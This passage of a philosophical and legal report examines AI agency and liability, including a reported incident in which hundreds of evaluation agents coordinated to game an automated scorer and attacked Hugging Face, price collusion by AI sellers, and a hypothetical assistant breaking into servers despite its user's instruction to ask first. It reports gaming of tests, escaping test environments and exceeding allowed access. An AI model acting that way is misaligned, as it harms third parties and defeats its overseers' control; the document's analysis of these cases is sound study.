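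*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) traces the idea of corporate agency to the philosopher Peter French, and reports the objection that actions cannot originate in a corporation. Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that an act originates in the person who moves their own body to perform it, and a corporation has no body to move. Pettit's answer is that when boiling water cracks a closed flask, a particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling explains why one molecule or another was bound to. Similarly, an engineer at Y pressed the button that released the update, but if she had been ill, someone else would have pressed it under Y's procedures.

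### What a company knows and wants in law

Courts had to attribute states of mind to companies long before philosophers agreed that companies could have them. If an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, American federal courts generally attribute the employee's intent to the company and hold it guilty.

English courts traditionally looked for a person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco supermarket charged a customer more than its poster advertised because the store manager hadn't checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that a store manager was not Tesco's directing mind, so his failure wasn't Tesco's. This rule favours large companies, whose directors are further from the work. In 2023, Parliament made companies liable for economic crimes that their senior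 managers commit while acting within their authority.

Knowledge may also be spread across several employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The court held that the jury could add together what different employees knew, partly because companies could otherwise avoid knowing things by dividing up the work. Courts have been less willing to find intent this way. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to combine innocent pieces of knowledge to show that a company had knowingly made false claims.

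Suppose one engineer at Y knows that the assistant ignores instructions to ask first, and another knows that it can break into servers. Together they know that it might break in without asking. But neither engineer wants it to, and combining what they know doesn't create a wish for it to do so.

Australia's federal criminal code also lets a prosecutor rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. The legal scholar Elise Bant goes further and argues that a company's systems and practices reveal what it intends. On her approach, if Y learned of the break-ins and kept the assistant running unchanged because it won so many bookings, a court could find an intention in that practice. After a single unexpected break-in, the court would have no such practice to examine.

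### Intending something together

People can also intend things together without forming a company. Michael Bratman extends his account of individual plans to cover this. Suppose two friends paint a house together. Each intends that *they* paint it, and intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Their detailed plans must fit together, so they can't go ahead while one insists on red and the other on blue. They also respond to each other as they work, and all of this is common knowledge between them. They can have different reasons for painting, such as wanting a nicer house and wanting to spend time together.

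Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves out what the friends owe each other. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, but she wouldn't be if they merely happened to be going the same way. Gilbert explains this by a *joint commitment*, which the walkers make together and neither can cancel alone. Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have such obligations, but thinks the obligations come from ordinary moral principles, such as those about promises.

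Bratman's account is easier to apply to AI agents because it requires plans that fit together in the right way. Gilbert's account also requires that the agents can commit themselves, and a program that writes "I promise" may not have promised anything.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. It intended each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave one another messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

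Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be completed in the intended way. They wanted to make an automated scorer pass them anyway, and they wrongly believed that it would check the record of their work and disqualify cheats. OpenAI hadn't used such a check, but the belief shaped days of their joint work. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information about the scorer there.

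An AI model examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
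| Resetting the program they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't check these classifications in detail. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on one of the models involved in the incident for analysis. Wijk later said the model's analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The number of messages is therefore much more reliable than the explanation of why the agents sent them.

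The agents divided up the work. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and those who accepted them often delegated parts to others. Agents became "owners" of shared resources and could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. One agent wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. The system worked less well when an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard no objections and went ahead.

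Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective", then tried to put off its experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to honour its commitment, and it seems to have given in. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, described such behaviour as "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. But several of these agents believed they had little to lose, because they thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing an answer they shouldn't have seen. An agent that still hoped to pass removed its experiment minutes before submitting its work, because the risk to its task seemed too high.

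Few agents objected to the attack. Of the 533 already using the message board, more than 90% joined in. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part because the attack was malicious. A search of the records found at most six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### One agent, many agents or OpenAI?

On Bratman's account of individual plans, hundreds of agents intended to attack Hugging Face. They chose the attack as a means to something else, divided it into steps and tried new routes when old ones failed.

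The teams that shared out the work also come close to Bratman's *shared* intention. They fitted their plans together and adjusted to one another on a board that all of them could read. But the agents were copies of a few models with similar tasks, so they might have made the same moves without intending anything together. Two of them, for example, separately had the idea of setting up a mailbox for replies. Similarity can't explain everything, since a later agent inspected a mailbox and copied it, and others waited for vetoes. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, so the co-operation could be partly a trained habit.

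Gilbert would find the reproach about honouring a commitment the most interesting evidence, because we expect such reproaches between people who are jointly committed. It shows that the agents used the language of obligation and that this language affected what they did. Whether they were obliged depends on whether such systems can commit themselves.

The agents on the board had something like a common belief, the false one about the scorer, and something like a common aim, but a single group agent would need more. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) argues that the collective lacked a stable definition and a unified procedure for making decisions. Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face one by one after reading that others had found a way in, and no committee or rule decided this for all of them. Some agents overwrote each other's work, and nothing ensured that the many judgments on the board were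 consistent. *The Hermon Moment* also warns against treating the most visible coordinator as the author of the whole project. That agent gave assignments related to the attack but wasn't one of the attack's main coordinators.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) sets a less demanding test. A group is a collective agent if an observer can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. An observer who treated the board as one agent trying to fool the scorer could have predicted that it would use up members with little to lose and turn to any promising source of information, but would have been surprised by the conflicts and by the agents that protected their own chances. By this test, the board was a collective agent to some degree, and more so on some days than on others.

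OpenAI fits List and Pettit's conditions far better than the board does. It has lasting aims and ways of making decisions, and it chose the tasks, launched the agents and reduced their safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour back more than two months and called it as much an alignment failure as a security failure. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also says that its product guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

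OpenAI's report calls the episode the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, the report also warns of dangerous actions "that no human directed". Rehak would object that such language draws attention away from the organisation that ran the agents, but it needn't, because a company can be careless about something that nobody directed. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. If so, running the evaluation was OpenAI's act, and the attack was a consequence that OpenAI didn't intend but had some reason to guard against.

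So the best description uses two levels. Many agents carried out the attack, in teams that may have shared intentions, and one company created and failed to control the conditions in which they acted. Calling the whole board a single agent adds little to this description and would not identify another party to whom Hugging Face could complain.

### Harm that no agent aims at

The agents that attacked Hugging Face meant to get into its systems, but a group of AI agents can also do harm that none of them is pursuing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways that groups of AI systems can fail. They can *miscoordinate* although they want the same thing, come into *conflict* because they want different things, or *collude* when people need them to compete. Testing each agent alone may not reveal any of these failures.

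In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), an experiment by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, five agents fished a shared lake. The lake could hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents left doubled each month up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so they can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, and these grow to 50. Even a catch of 10 tonnes each then empties the lake. Most of the models tested failed to keep the fish alive, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Today's models may do better, but an agent can overfish without being malicious or even stupid, because it gains from its own extra catch and shares the loss with four others.

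Collusion is harder to classify. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. Their instructions were to seek long-term profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents could see one another's past prices but couldn't talk, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. In a simulation that the testing company Andon Labs described in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending business and got rival agents to agree on prices. It planned to fix prices, so its intention is easy to identify.

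Jørgensen and colleagues' proposed test can help with the silent sellers. It builds on the causal games of Hammond and colleagues, which model how each agent's strategy depends on the world and on the other agents' strategies. The invented profits below are for two sellers who can each charge a high or a low price.

| Prices | Profits at first | Profits after a change in the market |
|---|---|---|
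| Both high | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Both low | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| One low, one high | 14 for the low seller, 2 for the high | 22 for the low seller, 2 for the high |

A seller who cares only about this round's profit always charges the low price, since 14 is more than 10 and 6 is more than 2. A single agent that owned both businesses would maximise the total, so it would charge two high prices before the change, for a total of 20, and one high and one low after it, for a total of 24. If the real sellers both charge high prices at first, they might be one collective agent, or each might fear a price war. If they then switch so that one of them earns only 2, the collective explanation becomes much stronger, unless they take turns or share the money. As with the tests for single agents, the proposed goal has to rule out some behaviour, because any behaviour fits some goal.

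The lake and the attack on Hugging Face give very different results when we ask who intended what happened.

| Account of intention | Emptying the lake | Attacking Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's plan (Bratman) | Nobody, because each agent plans only its own catch | Hundreds of agents |
| The reason for the act (Ward and colleagues) | Nobody, because no agent fishes in order to empty the lake | Agents that needed access to get what they wanted |
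| A shared plan (Bratman) | Nobody | Probably the teams that divided up the work |
| A joint commitment (Gilbert) | Nobody | The same teams, if AI agents can commit themselves |
| A group agent's aim (List and Pettit) | Nobody, because the group has no way of forming one | Doubtful for the board, and OpenAI had no such aim |
| A company's intent in law | Nobody, unless an employee wanted it or the company's practices reveal it | Nobody, on what OpenAI has reported |

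No one at the lake has even oblique intent, because no single agent's catch makes the collapse virtually certain. Neither the agents nor the company that sent them out would therefore have broken a law against intentionally destroying fish stocks. The company could still be found reckless or negligent, because recklessness and negligence depend on the risk it took. If it had read the experiments and released five agents without limiting their total catch, it would have known about that risk, even though no agent was trying to empty the lake.

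## Who pays when several companies had a part in the harm?

If Z sues for negligence, the court doesn't have to work out what the assistant, Alice or anyone at Y intended. Z has to prove four things about whichever party it sues:

1. *Duty.* The party had a legal duty to take care not to harm Z.
2. *Breach.* It took less care than it should have.
3. *Causation.* This failure caused Z's loss.
4. *Remoteness.* The loss was of a type that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

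IMDA's working group took Alice's case through these steps under Singapore law and ran into difficulties at every one.

### Did anyone owe Z a duty?

In Singapore, a duty of care depends on whether harm to the claimant was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough (which lawyers call *proximity*), and whether policy reasons count against a duty. The group generally agreed that each party could have foreseen that its carelessness might harm Z and the people whose documents leaked. Proximity was harder to establish. Y had no dealings with Z, and if Y owed Z a duty just because the assistant could reach Z's servers, Y might owe a duty to everyone.

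Some members of the group replied that parties with more control over where and how an agent works should consider whom it might harm. This seems right. Drivers owe a duty to other road users they have never met, and the duty is manageable because it covers only driving. Y's duty could similarly cover only the systems its assistant uses on customers' errands. Y would then owe a duty to Z, because Alice's document was on Z's servers. The people whose documents leaked are one step further removed from Y than Z is.

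Compensation can also depend on the kind of loss. English courts usually refuse it in negligence for purely financial loss, whereas Singapore's courts apply the same test for a duty of care to every kind of loss.

### What each party should have done

To decide whether anyone breached a duty, IMDA's group started from what each party controlled.

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care might have been |
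|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, data and safety tests | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and tell Y how often it fails to ask for confirmation |
| Tool maker | How the browser tool works and who can use it | Supply a tool that works, and perhaps block websites known to be harmful |
| Y | The choice of tools, the standing instructions and the approval features | Test whether the assistant obeys users and stays within the law, and add safeguards if it doesn't |
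| Alice | Her request, her extra instructions and any approvals | Tell the assistant to ask first, and perhaps watch what it does |
| Z | The security of its servers | Take the usual precautions for its industry, and perhaps some against AI agents in particular |
| People whose documents leaked | Where they kept their files | Nothing more |

Alice met the table's requirements, except that she didn't watch the assistant. IMDA suggests judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and such a user buys an assistant partly so she doesn't have to stay up until midnight. The group was less sure about Z. Websites can use puzzles meant to keep programs out, but it is unclear whether Z should have expected agents. If Z was careless, a court could reduce its compensation, and the people whose documents leaked might also be able to sue Z.

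Members disagreed about how much to expect of developers. Some thought developers should deal with general risks, such as bias and data leaks, and leave the risks of particular uses to the companies closer to those uses. Others thought developers should do more because they have the most control over the model. In Alice's case, both views would expect much the same of the developer, because a model that breaks into computers when it gets stuck is dangerous in almost any product.

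Y had warned Alice that the assistant might take unexpected actions. A warning can be part of taking reasonable care, but Alice couldn't tell from this one what to guard against, and Z never saw it.

It is still hard to say how many safeguards are enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board, Judge Learned Hand suggested a test that American courts still discuss. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

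B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a barrier that makes the assistant wait for its user would cost Y £1 million a year, including the customers it would lose. It would prevent 40 break-ins a year that cost other people £50,000 each, or £2 million in total. On these invented figures, Y is negligent if it leaves the barrier out. If the barrier cost £3 million, Y could leave it out without being negligent.

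### Which harm did they have to foresee?

Y might argue that nobody could have foreseen that an assistant that books restaurants would break into a server. IMDA's group thought this was at least arguable. But courts generally require only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the manner in which it came about.

The leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The Post Office had to pay because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

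IMDA applies the same reasoning to a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The company that deploys the agent may not foresee theft, but it can foresee that the agent might lose money through bad trades. If "financial loss" is the type of harm, the theft is only an unexpected way of causing it.

This argument is too quick, because a duty of care requires that harm to *this claimant* was foreseeable. Bad trades lose the company's or its clients' money, while theft harms strangers, so the risk of bad trades doesn't by itself make harm to strangers foreseeable. Similarly, Y could foresee that the assistant might waste Alice's money on the wrong class, but this doesn't show that Y could foresee a loss to Z.

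The result also depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of very hot liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt over a worker. His employer could have foreseen burns from a splash, but the court treated an eruption as a different kind of accident and awarded the worker nothing. It is hard to see why the eruption wasn't a new route to a familiar injury, as the boy's explosion was. Z's lawyers would call its loss "disruption to a service the assistant was using", and Y's would call it "damage from a burglary".

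Some members of IMDA's group suggested an easier argument for Z. They argued that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen that something unexpected will happen and has accepted the risk. Giving an agent more autonomy is also a choice. But "something might go wrong" is true of every harm an agent could do, so the remoteness test would no longer exclude any harm. IMDA notes that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone defined the type of harm more narrowly.

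Recent incidents have made some harms caused by AI agents easier to foresee. IMDA published its paper in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that OpenAI has since notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activities, which included using exposed credentials and injecting commands into databases. A provider that releases a similar agent now would find it hard to claim that unauthorised access is an unforeseeable type of harm, though it could still argue that it took reasonable precautions.

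### Proving which part failed

Z must also prove that somebody's carelessness caused the break-in. The model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions all affected what the assistant did. An expert can examine ordinary code for a mistake, although this is expensive and the owner may refuse to hand the code over. With a trained model, the fault may lie in the training data, and there is no rule for how many or how varied the examples must be. Some members of IMDA's group thought this made it almost impossible for a claimant to identify what went wrong. Others pointed out that courts have always had to deal with difficult evidence.

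The assistant's written reasoning could help Alice. If it is accurate, the assistant took her instruction into account and went ahead anyway. A better-worded instruction would then probably have made no difference, so any weakness in hers didn't cause the break-in.

If Z proves its case against more than one party, it can usually recover the whole loss from any of them, and they then divide it among themselves. Suppose Z loses £400,000 and a judge finds it 10% to blame for its own loss. Y pays Z the remaining £360,000. If the judge decides that the developer should bear a quarter of this, Y can recover £90,000 from the developer. Judges set these shares by considering how much each party's conduct contributed to the loss and how serious its fault was, rather than by using a formula such as the Shapley value. With a trained model, the experts may disagree about both the contribution and the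 fault.

### What the terms of use can do

Y's terms make Alice responsible for whatever the assistant does, so if Y has to pay Z, it might try to recover the money from her. Larger companies do the same to one another. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the developer passes the risk to Y, and Y passes it to Alice, she can't pass it on to anyone else. IMDA's group worried that consumers, who can't negotiate the terms and may not understand the risks, would bear most of them.

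These terms can't take away Z's claim against Y, because Z never agreed to them. Under the doctrine of *privity*, a contract normally binds only the people who made it, and only they can enforce it. So if Y had promised Alice that the assistant was safe, Z generally couldn't sue Y for breaking that promise. IMDA's group thought a disclaimer might still affect whether Y owes anyone a duty of care, but this makes much more sense for Alice, who could read it, than for Z.

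Alice does have an agreement with Z, since Z stores her document. If that agreement requires customers to pay for damage done through their accounts, Z's easiest claim could be against Alice, who had much less control over the assistant than Y did.

Some laws limit what companies can disclaim. Under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes, and it can exclude liability for other losses only if the term is reasonable. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks broad disclaimers may not survive a challenge. But more specific terms can be useful. IMDA gives the example of a company that lets agents buy goods and has a person review the purchases once a week. The company could agree with its suppliers that it may cancel any purchase within a week.

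### Paying without being at fault

Under *strict liability*, Z would have to show only that the assistant, or some defect in it, caused the loss, not that anyone was careless. The main argument for this is that victims shouldn't have to trace a fault through a system they can't inspect. IMDA's group considered making the developer, the provider and any deployer liable together, so that a victim could claim from any of them. The law could also name one company to pay first and recover the rest from the others, so Z wouldn't have to wait for experts to settle their disagreements about the model.

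Strict liability should still reward care. One objection is that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would pay just as much for any single break-in as one that didn't, but the careful company should have fewer break-ins. In the earlier example, Y would build the £1 million barrier under strict liability too, because it would save £2 million in compensation. If the barrier cost £3 million, Y would leave it out under either rule. Y would then pay for the 40 break-ins under strict liability, whereas the victims would bear the cost under negligence.

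Users might also become careless if somebody else always pays. Alice would have less reason to tell her assistant to ask first. But a law that makes Y strictly liable can still hold Alice liable for her own negligence, so this risk is a reason to design the rule carefully.

*Open-ended exposure* is a more serious problem. A faulty kettle can burn down a house, whereas an agent with access to a whole computer might do damage almost anywhere online. A company that can't estimate what it might owe may not be able to insure itself, and may stay out of the market. IMDA's group discussed several limits:

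- apply strict liability only to high-risk uses;
- apply it only when a business supplies an agent to a consumer;
- cap the amount a company can owe;
- cover only victims within one or two "hops" of the agent.

Each of these protects companies by leaving some losses with victims. A one-hop limit might cover Z, whose servers the assistant entered, but not the people who lost money to identity thieves. Another option is to keep the negligence rule but have courts presume a company was at fault unless it proves it was careful.

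A company might also be too small to pay for the harm it does, so a right to compensation may be worth little without insurance. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports that experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus event discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. This 1957 US law requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and in return caps what they owe.

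### Reservoirs and dogs

Judges have long imposed strict liability on risky activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had a reservoir built on his land, and the water burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. He had to pay even though only his contractors had been careless, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. Some members of IMDA's group thought an agent that exceeds its instructions is like the escaping water, while others didn't want to classify AI agents as dangerous things. Even if the rule applied to agents, it might not help Z. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords held that the type of damage must be foreseeable even under *Rylands*, so Z would face the same argument about foreseeability.

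Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, prefer to compare AI systems to animals. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that they draw on medieval English law and sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
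|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that advises businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners of "Pomeranian" and "pit bull" agents would pay for the harm their agents do, and pit bulls would need closer regulation. The researchers want regulators to keep "wolves" away from anything dangerous. They suggest industry-funded insurance pools or government funds to compensate victims who can't find the owner of the agent that harmed them. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that state who owns an agent and what it may do.

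Y may have underestimated the danger of selling an assistant that can operate a whole computer. Z could have used a tag to identify whose agent was in its servers, provided the assistant could not remove the tag. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were more like escaped dogs than wolves, because OpenAI launched and ran them, although Harvard Magazine offers the attack as one version of the wolf scenario.

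Traditional English law also distinguished between kinds of animals. The keeper of a bear was liable for any injury it caused, but a dog's owner was strictly liable only if he knew that this dog was inclined to bite. The rule for dogs would be stricter if applied to software, because all of Y's assistants run on the same model, so after one break-in Y would know about the risk from all of them.

### What legislators have done

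The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

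The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the claimant may need to show only that this is likely. A company can't use a contract to escape these rules. It generally has a defence, however, if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

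Yet the directive would help almost nobody in Alice's case. Z would get nothing because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. The identity thieves' victims suffered purely financial loss and breaches of privacy, which don't by themselves create liability under the directive's recitals, so they would have to rely on national law.

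California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A person's free and deliberate act can break the chain of causation between someone else's carelessness and the harm, and Y might have argued that the assistant's decision to break in did the same. AB 316 rules out that argument but doesn't make Y liable. Y can still present evidence that the break-in was unforeseeable, that its own conduct didn't cause the loss, or that somebody else was at fault.

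On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. The bill had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described its potential effects.

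Under the provision that MeriTalk describes, a developer with reasonable safeguards wouldn't have to pay, so the rule is less strict than Hawley's summary of his approach, "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability. The rule for operators is less clear, because it seems to depend on whether the *agent* was reckless, and recklessness is a state of mind. Hawley's own account, which MeriTalk also reports, is easier to apply. Users would be liable if they deployed an agent recklessly, which Alice didn't do.

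Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin had already introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, in 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* explains that the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

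### When everyone was careful

In the version of Alice's case where Y tested the assistant thoroughly before releasing it, Z would probably lose a negligence claim, and Hawley and Murphy's bill wouldn't make Y liable either. Unless the law made Y strictly liable, Z would bear the cost of a service that benefits Alice and Y.

Y's tests couldn't rule out as many as 300 break-ins a year in ten million errands. If each break-in cost its victims £10,000, the total would be £3 million, or 30p per errand. Under strict liability, Y could insure against that sum and add 30p to the price. Z would receive its money without showing that Y, the developer or Alice had done anything wrong. If customers wouldn't pay the extra 30p, that would suggest the errands weren't worth the damage they caused.

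## Could an AI system itself be held responsible?

If an insurer pays Z, nobody has to decide whether the assistant deserves blame. Many people will still feel that it did something wrong, because it broke into Z's servers after Alice had told it to ask first.

Whether the assistant can do wrong is a separate question from whether it can deserve blame. A four-year-old who hits his sister does wrong, but he deserves much less blame than an adult would. A third question is whether the law should make the assistant answerable, for instance by letting Z sue it. The law already makes companies pay for some harms that were nobody's fault, so it could make the assistant answerable without settling whether it can do wrong or deserve blame.

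### Could the assistant have done otherwise?

We usually blame people only if they could have acted differently, so it matters whether an AI system could have free will. List thinks it could. He sets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency.* The system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* More than one course of action is open to it.
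- *Causal control.* Those states make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether our best explanations of its behaviour must assume that it does. For example, a political scientist who explains why a woman voted for one party assumes that she could have voted for another and that her preferences made the difference. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence of a real capacity, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists.

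He doesn't think an AI system's mechanical make-up rules out free will, since people are made of cells that have no minds. Determinism looks like a bigger obstacle, because if the computer's state determines the assistant's next command, the assistant seems able to do only one thing.

List replies that what is possible depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold every electrical state of the computer fixed, only one command can follow. But when we describe the assistant as an agent, we mention only things like its goal, its instructions and what it has learned about Z's outage. Many electrical states fit that description, and some may lead the assistant to break in while others lead it to wait. If so, both options are open at the level of the agent, which List thinks is the level that matters for free will.

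Alternative possibilities count towards free will only in something that is already an agent. A tossed coin could also land either way if we describe the toss loosely, but nobody thinks it has a choice. It fails the first condition, because we gain nothing by explaining its fall in terms of goals.

Alice's assistant plausibly meets the first condition if its plans count as intentions. It also plausibly meets the second, because anyone who asks why it broke in rather than waiting is treating both as options. Causal control is easier to test. List requires that the system wouldn't have acted without the relevant state, and would have acted with it in similar circumstances. Suppose Y reran the night 1,000 times with the plan to break in left in the transcript, and 1,000 times with the plan deleted. If the assistant broke in 950 times with the plan and 20 times without it, the plan would be making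 the difference. If it broke in about equally often either way, the plan would have little or no effect on whether it broke in.

List would credit a system with free will only if treating it as a chooser explains its behavior clearly better than a mechanical description does. This excludes a simple chess program, which fits his conditions if we describe it as choosing moves, but which we can explain just as well as a rule that turns each position into the next. The assistant's freedom wouldn't necessarily depend on how little we understand its weights. Even if we had a complete account of the brain, it could still be useful to explain people's actions by their reasons, and the same could be true of software.

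### What blame may also require

Free will isn't enough for moral responsibility, even on List's view. He thinks great apes probably have free will, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

Formosa and colleagues use three toasters to illustrate what is missing. One burns people's hands. Another has a warning light because its designers wanted to prevent burns. An imaginary third turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. Only the third does anything like moral deliberation. Formosa and colleagues would consider even a system like this a moral agent, in a limited sense, only if it could deliberate across a wide range of new situations. They leave open whether a system without consciousness could do so.

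Y could test for this *responsiveness to moral reasons* by changing what is at stake. For example, Z's servers might also hold a hospital's records, so that a break-in would cut off doctors' access to them. If the assistant held back in many unfamiliar cases like this but carried on when its action was harmless, it would be responding to something like a moral reason, unlike a filter that blocked any task containing the word "hospital". If the assistant passed such tests and then ignored a reason it could have recognised, it would make sense to say that it did wrong.

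Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that good behaviour on such tests could never be enough. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms are moral zombies because they may do what a moral agent does but feel nothing. She argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is. She also argues that a being that can't feel can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons. In her view, an algorithm's "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

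The first part is too strong, because people born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to hurt others. Many wrongs, such as exposing a stranger's files, also need not involve pain. The second part is harder to answer, because people who can't feel pain still care about things. This part is close to the objection that nothing matters to an AI system, which also counts against calling the system an agent.

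A *first-person point of view* is a slightly different requirement. Formosa and colleagues mention an imaginary "Vulcan" that is conscious but never feels anything good or bad. It could notice from its own point of view that it had failed to achieve its goal. It would meet a requirement of consciousness but not Véliz's requirement of sentience, which includes pleasure and pain. Anyone who thinks the Vulcan could be to blame for a burglary should therefore base responsibility on something other than feeling.

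In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) offer an alternative based on the political philosophy of John Rawls. Rawls held that people count as full members of society because they have two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. They don't think current AI systems have these powers or that future ones will acquire them by accident, though developers might soon be able to build them in. The powers also have to last. A session that ends after a few minutes could perhaps be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could have a conception of the good.

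Other philosophers connect blame with *the capacity to be addressed and to answer*. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson described blame as part of our relationships with one another, and later philosophers developed this into the idea that blaming someone is a way of making a demand of them. Z's owners could already type their complaint to the assistant and receive a fluent apology. But the session that broke in would probably have ended by then, so a new one would be apologising for something it had only read about. The apology also wouldn't change what the assistant did for its next customer. The assistant would come closer to answering the complaint if it kept it in memory and acted differently because of it for months.

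### Do companies show that feelings don't matter?

We blame companies even though they have no feelings. List thinks the case for free will in AI systems resembles the case for free will in organised groups. He cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who thinks companies act on their own reasons rather than being controlled by outside forces, and are morally responsible for what they do.

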